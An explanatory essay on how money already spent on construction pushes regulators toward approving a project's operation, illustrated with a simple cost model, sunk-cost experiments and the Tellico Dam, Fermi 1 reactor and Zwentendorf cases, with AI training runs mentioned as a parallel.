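# Sunk-cost pressure on regulators when approval follows expensive construction or AI training

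## Why refusal gets harder once the money is spent

Some projects need official permission twice. For decades, a company that wanted a nuclear reactor in the United States applied first for a permit to build the plant and then, often many years later, for a license to operate it. Drug companies need permission to test a new medicine on people and, after the trials, approval to sell it. A large AI model is produced by a training run, a computation on data that can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A government could likewise require approval before training, before release to users, or at both points.

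Between the two decisions, the applicant spends a great deal of money, and part of it becomes a sunk cost, which nobody can recover whatever the regulator decides next. Critics of two-step approval have long suspected that this settles the second decision in advance. Two Supreme Court justices, dissenting in a 1961 case about the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, warned that by the time of the second decision the "momentum" would favor the applicant. This momentum can come from several mechanisms, ranging from errors of judgment to correct reasoning. This section covers the correct reasoning first because a regulator can't remove it by being more careful.

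### The arithmetic

Let B stand for the benefit of operating the finished project, C for the cost of building it and H for the expected harm from operating it. Let S stand for the salvage value, meaning whatever the owner can still recover if the regulator refuses: the resale price of the land, say, or the worth of the turbines to another plant. Suppose the regulator wants only the best total outcome and measures everything in the same units. Before construction, it should approve the project if

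B − H > C

Once the plant stands, C has gone and no decision brings it back. Approval yields B − H and refusal yields S, so the regulator should now approve if

B − H > S

Suppose a project has a benefit of B = 10, a construction cost of C = 6 and a salvage value of S = 1. The most harm a regulator should accept is 4 before construction (10 − 6) and 9 afterwards (10 − 1). If the expected harm is 7, building and running the project would produce a net loss of 3 compared with never starting (10 − 7 − 6), so a regulator asked in advance turns it down. If the plant already exists, refusal means a total loss of 5 (the 6 spent, less 1 of salvage) and approval means a loss of 3, so the same regulator is right to approve it, even though its values and evidence haven't changed.

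The two thresholds differ by C − S, the part of the spending that is sunk. If the owner could resell everything at cost, S would equal C and the timing of the decision would make no difference. Specialized equipment resells for much less than it cost, so the gap is large. S can even fall below zero if dismantling costs more than the scrap brings in, although operating a plant usually only postpones that expense.

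Regulators keep a second decision because construction takes years and they expect to learn something in the meantime. But once the money is spent, they can act on less of what they learn. Suppose a regulator issues the first permit believing the harm to be 2, then discovers that it is 8. It would not have allowed construction had it known, but it should let the finished plant run because the construction cost can't be recovered. Refusal is justified only if the harm is above 9, so the second review stops only the most harmful plants.

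Some laws don't leave this weighing to the regulator. US nuclear law requires a plant to give the public adequate protection before it may operate. Such a standard doesn't include C or S, so on paper the threshold stays the same after the money is spent. But someone must still judge whether the plant meets it, and the pressures described below can affect that judgment.

Developers can also foresee that refusal gets harder once the money is spent. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reprints the remarks of a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. The executive expected that by the time opponents challenged the licenses, the concrete would be in the ground and "no one in their right mind will stop us." Arkes and Blumer treat this as an appeal to irrational thinking, which it partly is, but the plan would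 also work on a regulator who reasoned flawlessly.

### The fallacy, and how well the experiments support it

A regulator who follows the rule above ignores C once the plant exists. Counting C at that point is the sunk-cost fallacy. In the example, suppose the harm is 9.5 and the regulator approves the finished plant because refusal would waste the 6 already spent. That is a mistake, because operating the plant is worth 0.5 and salvaging it is worth 1.

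Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a radar-invisible plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10 percent to finish its own plane. Another 60 students read about the same rival and the same $1 million expense, but in their version the company had not started the project, and only 10 wanted to go ahead. Besides the money already spent, the first version also included a nearly finished plane, so a wish to complete things may explain part of the gap.

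In a variant closer to a regulator's position, the students judged the decision of a company they did not run. The effect was slightly smaller but still large, with 37 of 58 in favor of finishing the plane and 2 of 37 in favor of starting it. Separate groups estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 out of 100 among those who read that the money had already been spent, and 34 among the others. Past spending may therefore distort the second decision in a less obvious way, by inflating the estimate of B.

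Arkes and Blumer also tested real purchases by selling season tickets at a university theater to 60 people, randomly charging some the full $15 and giving others a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets each, and the two discount groups used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. This is modest evidence, with fewer than 20 people in each group, and it suggests that the effect wears off. A later experiment, in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), gives a better idea of the effect's size. People worked to earn a lottery and were then offered a plainly better one in exchange, but 23 percent kept the worse lottery. About a third of this reluctance to switch came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more for owning it.

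Escalation of commitment, a related idea with a longer time span, means continuing or increasing an investment in a failing course because of what has already gone into it. The organizational psychologist Barry Staw introduced it in 1976 with a business exercise in which participants played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two product lines would get $10 million in development money, while others learned that a different officer had chosen. They all then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the lines. When the chosen line had done badly, participants who had picked it gave it far more of the new money than those who had not.

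The finding applies directly to agencies that issue both permits, but it has held up poorly in later tests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in the Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated the exercise with 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants put more money into whichever line looked more promising. They had dropped a step in which the people responsible for the first choice briefly justified it, which may have contributed to the original effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the stricter protocols of experimental economics and found that people respond differently to bad news when they made the first investment and it lost money. Personal responsibility probably matters under some conditions,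 but it won't necessarily sway a given official.

One remedy is to give the second decision to someone who did not make the first. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organization, whereas most earlier studies had used students, and found support for it under some conditions.

Past spending can also make people too quick to abandon a project. *Knee deep in the big muddy* (Drummond, 2015) describes experiments in which experienced decision-makers cut their investment as a budget ran out, even though an exhausted budget doesn't indicate whether the project is worth completing. A regulator appalled by a plant's cost overruns could make the same error by counting them against approval, though they have no bearing on whether the plant should run.

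### Jobs, bills and the earlier permit

Even a regulator that avoids all of these errors still answers to people who lose by a refusal. A company that has borrowed to build a power plant owes interest whether or not the plant earns anything, and an idle plant can bankrupt it. If the company is allowed to pass the cost on, its customers pay higher bills for a plant that generates no electricity. Workers who expected permanent jobs don't get them. Much of this is about who bears a loss that has already happened, and a refusal makes that loss visible and identifies the people who bear it.

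Other exit costs are real and lower S, so a regulator who takes them into account is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Drummond lists penalties to contractors, redundancy payments and the expense of ripping out half-finished work, and gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, which faced possible charges of about £1 billion, later reduced to about £650 million, for leaving a project to computerize British patient records.

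Drummond also points to outsiders who invest heavily because they expect a project to be finished, and to the embarrassment of admitting failure in public. Elected officials defend continuing as a way to avoid waste. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a very expensive canal project, Senator Jim Sasser argued that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested." His argument nearly states the sunk-cost fallacy outright, and Arkes and Blumer observe that a senator would be unlikely to use it unless he expected it to persuade people.

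An agency that allows construction on a site and later refuses operation because of that site will be asked why it allowed construction. It can say that it has learned something new, which is often true, but the builder's lawyers and creditors will say that the agency misled them. Staw and a colleague later traced escalation of commitment at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, where earlier decisions made it harder for the builder to stop.

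### Hold-up

Sunk costs also weaken the developer's bargaining position. Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit of 10, and someone who can block the project demands a change that will cost the developer K. Before construction, the developer will agree only if K is below 4, since anything more would turn the project into a loss. After construction, it would recover only the salvage value of 1 by walking away, so it will agree to any K below 9. It would therefore accept a demand costing 7, even though it would end up 3 worse off than if it had never built. Economists call this hold-up, where one side makes an investment that is worth little elsewhere and the other uses that to extract better terms.

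The Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming came close to this position in 1978. A group of public power bodies was building it to store cooling water for a 1,500-megawatt coal-fired power station. The State of Nebraska and two environmental organizations went to court and succeeded in halting construction, arguing among other things that lower flows downstream would damage a stretch of the Platte River where endangered whooping cranes rest on migration. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the builders then agreed to cap their annual water use, guarantee releases from the reservoir and pay $7.5 million into a trust fund for the cranes' habitat. A federal committee let the dam go ahead on condition that the builders kept those promises, even if the settlement fell through.

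Probably no one abused their leverage at Grayrocks. The terms dealt with a harm that government biologists had identified, and $7.5 million is small compared with the cost of a power station that size. But the builders negotiated with their dam half built and a court order against them, which made it hard for them to dispute whether the river needed the water.

This leverage depends on a believable threat of refusal. In the numerical example, a regulator facing a harm of 7 does better to approve the finished plant than refuse it, and a developer who knows this can reject the conditions and wait. The same sunk cost weakens both sides, and the advantage goes to whichever side can commit to its position. At Grayrocks, the court had already stopped the work, so the builders could not dismiss the threat as empty. Developers who foresee hold-up may decline to build or ask for fixed terms before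 they spend anything.

### Tellico Dam

The hearing on Grayrocks also covered the Tellico Dam, a project that ended very differently. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that runs dams and power plants, began building the dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It would have no generators of its own, but a canal would carry its water to the turbines of a neighboring dam. The TVA also expected the lake to attract industry, housing and boats. In 1973 a biologist found the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river the lake would cover. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act the same year, and Section 7 barred federal agencies from actions that would jeopardize a listed species or destroy its critical habitat.

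Opponents of the dam sued in 1976. The TVA argued that the Act did not apply to a project already under way, and Congress seemed to agree. According to the case summary in Open Casebook, an online collection of legal texts, Congress approved money for the dam every year, and in 1977 the appropriations committees of both houses recommended the full amount even though an appeals court had by then forbidden the dam's completion. The Supreme Court upheld that ban in June 1978, when the dam was largely complete. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (2011), Section 7 depended only on a biological finding and could block a federal project regardless of the economic consequences. The judges' test therefore included neither C nor S.

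Congress responded by allowing economic considerations to count again. It created a committee of senior federal officials, with a member from the state concerned, that could exempt a project by five votes out of seven. To grant an exemption, the committee had to find that no reasonable and prudent alternative existed and that the project's benefits "clearly outweigh" those of the alternatives. If the committee did not decide on Tellico and Grayrocks within 90 days, the two projects would be exempt automatically.

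The Department of the Interior's (1979) staff report for the committee compared finishing the reservoir with removing the earthen part of the dam and developing the valley around a free-flowing river. It left out all the money already spent, $103.2 million by February 1977, and gave its figures as annual equivalents.

| Millions of dollars a year | Finish the reservoir | Develop the river |
|---|---|---|
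| Benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining construction and running costs | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Value of the land in other uses | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Net | −0.72 | −1.19 |

For a half-built project, the rule also subtracts the remaining cost, R: finish if B − H − R > S. With B at 6.50, R at 3.19 and S at 4.03, the reservoir failed the test even if the loss of the fish counted for nothing. Charles Schultze, the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the committee that the project was 95 percent complete and that finishing it still did not pay, "which says something about the original design." The 95 percent figure was somewhat high, since about $35 million of an estimated $144.8 million remained to be spent, including $14.5 million to enlarge the spillways for bigger floods than the designers had foreseen. On January 23, 1979, all seven members voted against an exemption.

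The verdict depended on how the land was valued. The TVA had acquired about 38,000 acres, which the staff valued at $40 million on the open market. Because the TVA could have sold the land, this was salvage value. The TVA instead treated the land as a sunk cost and entered it at zero, which turned an annual loss of $0.72 million into a gain of more than $3 million. Labeling a recoverable asset as sunk makes completion look better than it is, so owners who want to finish a project have an incentive to do it.

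The staff's figure is also debatable. They converted the land's price into an annual cost at an interest rate of 10 percent, the private rate, but used 6⅝ percent for everything else. At the lower rate, the land would have cost about $2.8 million a year, and the reservoir's benefits would have exceeded its costs by roughly half a million dollars. But the staff had generally used the top of the range for the reservoir's benefits, and they had put no price on the fish or on some 280 archaeological sites, many of them connected to Cherokee history. Finishing the nearly complete dam was probably about break-even before counting the harm to the fish and the sites. That was enough for the committee to decide against the dam, because the legal test required benefits that clearly outweighed those of the alternatives.

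The TVA's 1968 analysis attributed $8.1 million a year, about half of the dam's claimed benefits, to new employment, according to a San José State University comparison with the committee's analysis. The committee's staff counted no benefit from jobs, on the principle that a job drawn to one region usually comes at the expense of another. The staff also cited the TVA's own forecast that developing the river would create slightly more jobs within ten years than the reservoir would, 3,025 against 2,675, though with lower total wages. Tennessee's entire congressional delegation still wanted the dam. Its members sent the committee the results of a postal poll whose question began with the statement that the dam was 95 percent complete. Of the 13,046 respondents, 82 percent favored completion.

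In September 1979 Congress passed a spending bill with a clause ordering the TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. President Carter signed it, and the TVA closed the gates that November. The committee that had refused played no part in the original decision, whereas Congress had voted money for Tellico every year since 1966. We would expect this pattern from Staw's experiment, but also from ordinary regional politics, since the lake was for Tennessee and taxpayers in every other state helped pay for it.

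## Fermi 1: the dispute over construction permits that reached the Supreme Court in 1961

In a case about Fermi 1, a reactor still under construction near Detroit, US courts considered the argument that money already spent would push a regulator toward approval. The dispute concerned the two-step procedure of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which required a construction permit first and an operating license later. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member agency, decided on both and was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. The case ended with the Supreme Court's decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

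The AEC had already used a similar process for a research reactor at North Carolina State. The college needed approval before it could commit funds to such a long project, but it didn't yet have a complete design. According to *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC gave a conditional approval in two steps. The practical case for two decisions is that applicants want some assurance before they pay for a detailed design, but a regulator can't fully judge a plant without one.

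### The permit of 1956

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities and equipment makers led by the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. A fast breeder splits atoms with fast neutrons, which most reactors slow down, and uses the surplus neutrons to make plutonium fuel from a surrounding blanket of uranium-238, which is not itself a fuel. PRDC's reactor would produce about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. About two million people lived within 30 miles of the site.

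Engineers had little experience with such reactors. In November 1955, part of the core of EBR-I, a small government breeder in Idaho, had melted during an experiment. Its nuclear reaction sped up under some conditions as the core got hotter, and engineers were not sure why. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, describes how this affected the review of PRDC's plans. In June 1956, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, told the AEC that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run safely at the site. The committee also doubted that experiments would supply the information before PRDC planned to apply for its operating license.

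One member of the committee, the Harvard physicist and engineer Harvey Brooks, was more optimistic about the known problems but worried about unknown ones. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that many could be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affected safety. A prototype was meant to find them, and some of his colleagues wanted one at a remote site regardless of what the experiments showed.

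The AEC's staff thought PRDC could solve the problems in time, and on August 1 the commissioners voted three to one to issue a provisional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before the safety requirements had been met. But he thought that the chances of success were good and that waiting might delay an important program. Thomas Murray voted against the permit because the advisers had not changed their view.

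PRDC had begun spending well before the vote. It had chosen August 8 for the groundbreaking more than a month before the safety committee met. On June 28 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional subcommittee that the company had already spent $8 million of its own money and that he intended to attend the ceremony. That was nearly a fifth of the $43.2 million that PRDC later gave as the project's total cost. By the time of the first decision, therefore, PRDC already had some sunk costs and the head of the agency had made a public commitment.

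On August 31 three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. The unions were concerned about safety, but Mazuzan and Walker report that their leaders also wanted the government, rather than private utilities, to lead the development of nuclear power, and that a senator who was feuding with Strauss had encouraged them to intervene. The AEC granted the hearing but refused to suspend the permit. Construction continued during the hearing and the court cases that followed, so sunk costs grew over nearly five years of argument about their danger.

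During the hearing, the AEC also signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research and other help. When a congressional committee declined to authorize the money, Strauss, the AEC's chairman, objected that PRDC had already spent "very substantial sums in reliance on the commission's understanding" and was entitled to it. He was defending a subsidy, and he insisted that the contract did not prejudge the safety question. But he was citing PRDC's past spending as a reason to keep supporting the project, and his agency would decide on its operating license. The unions asked that he be disqualified, and he took no part in the AEC's decision.

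### Two findings on safety

The Act required a finding of adequate protection before operation but didn't specify what the AEC had to find before construction, so the agency set that standard in its own Regulation 50.35. To issue a provisional construction permit, the AEC needed enough information to give "reasonable assurance" that a plant "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk. Applicants could leave out technical information if they explained what was missing and when they would supply it. Before operation, the AEC had to make a definitive finding that the final design would not endanger the public.

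The AEC confirmed the permit in May 1959. It found reasonable assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit," a qualification it had not included in the same finding five months earlier. It admitted that no one had "positively established" that a reactor of this type and size could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. It expected research to settle the matter before PRDC finished the plant, and said it would demand more assurance for the operating license than it had for the construction permit.

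The AEC was promising to be strictest after construction, when refusal would cost the most. A pure weighing of costs and benefits recommends the reverse. If the AEC kept its word, a project with good prospects could start while questions were still open, and the AEC could stop it if the answers turned out badly. Otherwise, the weaker finding it made before construction would be the only real check. The unions argued that so large an investment would always create irresistible pressure to let the plant run. The commissioners replied that PRDC was taking a financial risk "with its eyes wide open" and that the idea of such pressure was "quite absurd."

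### The appeals court accepts the argument

In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for the unions by two votes to one. Judge Henry Edgerton's opinion in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960) held that the AEC must find a reactor safe to operate before allowing its construction. Edgerton relied partly on the wording and history of the Act and partly on sunk costs. If a company invested enormous sums without knowing that its reactor would be safe, he wrote, the pressure to permit operation anyway "will be great and may be irresistible." PRDC put its costs at $44 million, and the AEC expected an overrun.

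The judges also had to decide whether the unions could sue, because an unfinished reactor exposes nobody to radiation. They concluded that PRDC would very probably get an operating license if it kept its permit. They based this mainly on the AEC's own confidence that research would justify a license. They cited no example to support the claim about irresistible pressure, and there were probably few to cite because the industry was so young.

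Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, complained that the majority had drawn its premise "out of thin air." He wrote that the companies behind PRDC were industrial giants that could afford to lose $40 or $50 million and knew they were gambling. If the reactor failed the safety test, they would own a "white elephant." Burger conceded that in a mature industry such as broadcasting, heavy spending on equipment might subtly influence a licensing decision. But he refused to believe that commissioners under oath would approve a dangerous reactor to rescue investors, and he said the courts could intervene if they did.

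Burger was right that a loss is easier to impose on an owner who knowingly accepted the risk and can survive it. But PRDC's owners might not have borne the whole loss, since 14 of its 21 members were utilities and might have tried to recover some of it from their customers.

*Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, described the ruling as a substantial legal restriction on private reactor development. The court had given PRDC 15 days to stop building, but the company obtained a stay and kept building. In its report on the ruling, Time put the plant's cost at $83 million, nearly twice the 1957 estimate, although the two figures may not cover the same items.

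### The Supreme Court's answer

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on June 12, 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Act clearly provided for a step-by-step procedure and that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until the second step. The AEC had followed the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and Congress had never objected. Brennan also thought the procedure was sensible because reactor technology was changing quickly, and problems that looked insoluble might be solved "tomorrow, perhaps in the very process of construction itself."

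Brennan recognized that the unions' real claim was that the AEC could not be trusted to ignore PRDC's investment. The government and PRDC had both conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider it. PRDC was building at its own risk, Brennan wrote, and might never receive an operating license. Before it received one, PRDC would have to submit a full report on the hazards, and the safety committee would have to publish its advice. The unions could also contest the license at a hearing and afterwards in court. Even with a license, PRDC would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

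The ban on considering the investment is the weakest part of this answer, because officials who want to save a plant can decide that a doubtful design is safe enough without mentioning the plant's cost. The investment could also raise a commissioner's estimate of safety without any deliberate breach of the law, as it raised estimates of success in Arkes and Blumer's experiment. The other safeguards are stronger, because they let outsiders examine the estimate. Brennan wrote that the Court "cannot assume" that the AEC would exceed its powers. Judges reviewing an agency usually presume that it will follow the law, so his statement is weak evidence of how officials would behave.

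Raising the power in steps also had a technical basis. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the project, had testified at the AEC's hearing about tests that make a reactor's power oscillate. He said that tests at 50 to 100 megawatts of heat would give warning if the reactor was going to become unstable at 300 megawatts. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious members of the safety committee, agreed that such tests were valuable but wanted engineers to identify the cause of EBR-I's instability first. These tests require a finished reactor, so no review before construction can replace them. Raising the power in steps also makes it easier for a regulator to say no, because holding a reactor at low power until its owner fixes a fault costs far less than scrapping it, although the owner has already spent the construction money by the first step.

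Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, wrote in dissent that the AEC had to settle the safety question before construction or not at all. Once millions had been invested, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant," partly because of the wish to save the investment and partly because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Burger had used the same phrase for a loss that would fall on PRDC, but Douglas saw that a white elephant would also embarrass the AEC, all the more because its own advisers had expressed doubts before construction.

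Turnover reduced this embarrassment for individual commissioners. Of the three who decided in 1958 and 1959 to keep the permit in force, only Vance had voted on it in 1956. But new commissioners inherit their agency's reputation, and this agency was still responsible for making nuclear power succeed.

### The Humphrey amendment and the industry's complaint

Both sides in the Supreme Court relied on what Congress had said in 1954. During the debate on the Act, Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed an amendment that would have barred the AEC from issuing a construction permit until it had completed the procedures for considering a license. He feared that a company would get its permit easily, spend heavily and then press for permission to operate. He said there would be "considerable pressure, and justifiably so," to license a plant that the AEC had allowed someone to build. The word "justifiably"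 suggests he thought that a company in that position would have a fair claim, not that the commissioners would be corrupt or confused.

Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured Humphrey that a license and a construction permit "are equivalent" and that the amendment was unnecessary. Humphrey withdrew it. Edgerton and Douglas took this exchange to mean that the full safety standard applied before construction. Brennan thought it concerned only procedure, because the change that Hickenlooper said had solved the problem dealt with hearings and judicial review.

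Brennan's reading fits the text of the Act better. Section 185 lists several conditions that a finished plant must still meet, including a finding that it will operate in conformity with the Act, and these conditions would have little purpose if the permit had settled everything. But his reading doesn't answer Humphrey's worry, because an extra hearing before construction relieves the later pressure only if it settles whether the plant will be safe to run.

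Industry witnesses told Congress in 1954 that they feared the opposite outcome, in which a company would spend heavily on a reactor and then be refused a license. They considered this unfair and likely to discourage investment. One of them represented the Detroit Edison group from which PRDC later grew. Congress left the bill unchanged, and the industry failed again in 1955 to get Section 185 amended.

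These complaints are some evidence that a finished plant was not certain to be allowed to operate, since companies don't usually lobby twice against a refusal they consider impossible. The complaints don't show that refusal was likely, because even a small chance of losing a whole plant is worth lobbying against.

The unions argued in the appeals court that an early safety finding would protect the public and also give companies the assurance they needed to invest. PRDC nevertheless defended the two-step procedure, because a strict test in 1956 would probably have meant no permit. The choice was between starting early at the risk of a later refusal and waiting for more evidence to gain more certainty. In 1989 the regulator provided the second option by creating a combined license issued before construction.

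### The license, the fuel melt and the closure

PRDC still had to pass the second test. In October 1962 the safety committee reviewed its application to run the plant, now named Fermi 1, at up to 1 megawatt of heat, compared with the 200 megawatts planned for the first core. The committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) concluded that this would be safe. The committee wrote that its reservations of 1955 and 1956 "have been removed" by data from the years since on core distortion, the containment and the other questions it had raised.

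Brennan and Douglas would both have predicted that the AEC would license a finished plant, so the approval alone doesn't show which of them was right. The committee's change of mind is better evidence, and it favors Brennan. Its members were outside advisers who had withheld their endorsement in 1956, so they had no earlier approval to defend, and they gave specific technical reasons. But they knew the plant was already built, and that may have influenced them. The AEC also never had to show that it would have refused the license if the new data had been bad.

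The committee's reasons also weaken one of Brennan's arguments. The operating experience it cited came from British and Soviet fast reactors and from two new cores in EBR-I, and none of it depended on building Fermi 1. PRDC's own research also contributed, and the company might not have paid for it without a permit, but much of the evidence would have been available anyway. Under Edgerton's rule, PRDC might have had to wait until about 1962 to start building, but it would probably not have had to give up the project.

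The chain reaction first started in August 1963, and PRDC kept the reactor at very low power for more than two years. The safety committee issued another report in November 1964, according to the NRC's list of *ACRS 1964 Letter Reports*. The AEC issued the high-power license in December 1965. It made PRDC proceed in stages, as Brennan had said it would.

In June 1966, instruments showed that the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the sodium leaving others (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). By August the difference was 40 percent or more. The operators suspected faulty instruments and moved four assemblies to check. On October 5, with the reactor at about 15 percent power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. According to the NRC's page on *Fermi 1*, no abnormal release reached the environment.

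A safety feature had caused the melting. Late in the design, engineers had added six metal guides at the bottom of the reactor vessel to spread out molten fuel so that it couldn't restart a chain reaction, a danger the safety committee had raised in 1956. Two of the thin zirconium liners covering the guides came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the core, where they blocked the flow of coolant. Brooks had warned about this kind of surprise, in which a small detail has a serious effect. PRDC later decided that the guides had no useful safety function and removed them.

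The accident partly supports both sides. The damage stayed inside the plant, as the AEC had judged it would, but the reactor was running at low power, so the accident did not severely test the containment. The reviewers had missed the fault even though they had waited for the final design, so a 1956 finding on a general type of reactor would have been even less likely to catch it. Edgerton's rule would have required more evidence before construction, but reviewers working from drawings could have overlooked a loose liner just as easily. Brooks's prototype would have been more likely to reveal the fault, and at a remote site the same fault would have put far fewer people at risk.

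In December 1969 the safety committee reviewed PRDC's preparations for a restart (*Report on Enrico Fermi 1*, 1969). The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident. By 1972 its fuel was nearing the end of its useful life, and in November PRDC decided to decommission the plant. PRDC had been able to run the reactor above 1 megawatt for a total of only about three years. Neither of the AEC's safety findings had required the commission to consider whether the plant would be worth its cost. The last of the sodium left the site in 1984, and the NRC estimates that the site will close in 2032.

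## Zwentendorf: a finished reactor stopped by referendum in 1978

The AEC licensed Fermi 1, but Austria turned down a reactor that was ready to run. The country's only nuclear power plant, a boiling-water reactor of about 700 megawatts at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was complete when voters rejected it by less than one percentage point on November 5, 1978. It has never produced nuclear power. However, voters made this decision, and licensing officials never had to give a final answer.

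### How the decision reached the voters

Both of Austria's main parties supported nuclear power at first. According to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an audio guide from the House of Austrian History (hdgö), a government of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) decided on the plant in 1968. The Social Democrats (SPÖ) under Chancellor Bruno Kreisky took over the project after coming to power in 1970. GKT, a joint company of Austrian utilities, broke ground on April 4, 1972.

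Few people objected to the plant. *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer's history of Austria's turn against nuclear power, reports that more than half of local residents favored it in the early 1970s and over 30 percent were indifferent. When the campaigner Walther Soyka came to the 1972 construction hearing with proxies from more than 900 people, the state police ordered him out of the room.

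The first large protests opposed other reactors. Between 1973 and 1975, people in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, campaigned against a planned Swiss plant at Rüthi, a few kilometers across the border, and about 20,000 joined one demonstration. Others fought a second Austrian plant, at St. Pantaleon near Linz. By 1976 the local groups had formed a national movement. That autumn the government began a series of public debates to reassure people, but opponents filled the halls and journalists reported their objections across the country. According to the Österreichische Mediathek, the national audiovisual archive, radio news had barely covered Austria's nuclear program until then. The national debate therefore started after GKT had built most of the Zwentendorf plant.

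The planned plant at St. Pantaleon offers a rough comparison. The government postponed it and then dropped it before construction began, whereas stopping Zwentendorf took a national vote. Sunk-cost pressure predicts this difference, but people around Linz were also more hostile to the St. Pantaleon plant than Zwentendorf's neighbors were to theirs.

Kreisky's SPÖ had an absolute majority in parliament and could have authorized Zwentendorf on its own, but it wanted the ÖVP to share the responsibility. The ÖVP had watched Sweden's opposition parties defeat the Social Democrats in 1976 after a campaign about nuclear power. Its chairman, Josef Taus, steered it toward approving nuclear power in principle while treating the safety questions as unsettled. *Politische Kultur, nationale Identität und Atomenergie* (Bayer, 2013), an earlier thesis by the same historian, describes five conditions that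 the ÖVP set and the SPÖ would not accept, including a personal guarantee of safety from the chancellor. At the end of June 1978 Kreisky announced a referendum, which he had rejected a few months earlier. In July parliament passed a bill that would allow the plant to operate if the voters agreed.

The opposition ÖVP saw an advantage in leaving the government to defend the finished plant alone, although the usual account of momentum assumes that politicians will rally to such a plant. All the construction had taken place under the SPÖ, so the ÖVP could treat the plant as the government's problem, even though Staw's experiment would lead us to expect unusual loyalty from the party that had made the original choice.

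### The result and the ban

Of 3.18 million valid votes, 50.47 percent were against the bill and 49.53 percent were for it, a margin of about 30,000. The result was a surprise because polls had given supporters a clear lead. Turnout was 64.1 percent, so slightly less than a third of registered voters voted No.

Accounts differ on whether the plant already had its permits. The former campaigner Heinz Stockinger states in *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, published by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE in 1998, that the plant had every authorization it needed. But according to Bayer, a Yes vote would have granted the operating permit, so GKT can't have had one yet.

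The No vote stopped the bill but left the existing licensing procedure in force, so officials could in principle still have used it to license Zwentendorf. Parliament ruled this out on December 15, 1978, when all three parties voted for a law that prohibited the use of nuclear fission for energy supply. In 1999, Parliament made the ban part of constitutional law.

The licensing authority never refused the plant, and it was probably heading toward approval. During the campaign, experts from the licensing procedure argued in public with Alexander Tollmann, a geologist who doubted that the site was safe in an earthquake. Zwentendorf is good evidence that voters can stop a finished reactor, but it is weak evidence about whether a regulator would.

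### What Austria had spent

Published accounts put the plant's cost at 5.2, 8 or 14 billion schillings. The newspaper Jungle World gives 5.2 billion as the cost of construction and 14 billion as the total by March 1985. *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, an entry in Nonument's online record of neglected architecture, attributes the whole 14 billion to construction. This is probably a mistake, because 14 billion schillings is slightly more than a billion euros at Austria's later conversion rate of 13.76 schillings to the euro, and the owners had invested only hundreds of millions of euros by the time of the vote.

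The middle figure comes from a newspaper column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1987) and is the cost at completion in 1978. Meadows gives no breakdown, but the 8 billion could include the first load of fuel and interest from the construction period. A debt of 8 billion growing at 9 percent a year would reach about 14 billion by March 1985, so the three figures may well be for the same plant at different stages.

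The best-supported figure for construction is 5.2 billion. When Austrians voted in November 1978, the owners had already spent that much, or perhaps 8 billion. The 14 billion figure includes spending from the following six years, which the owners could still have avoided at the time of the vote.

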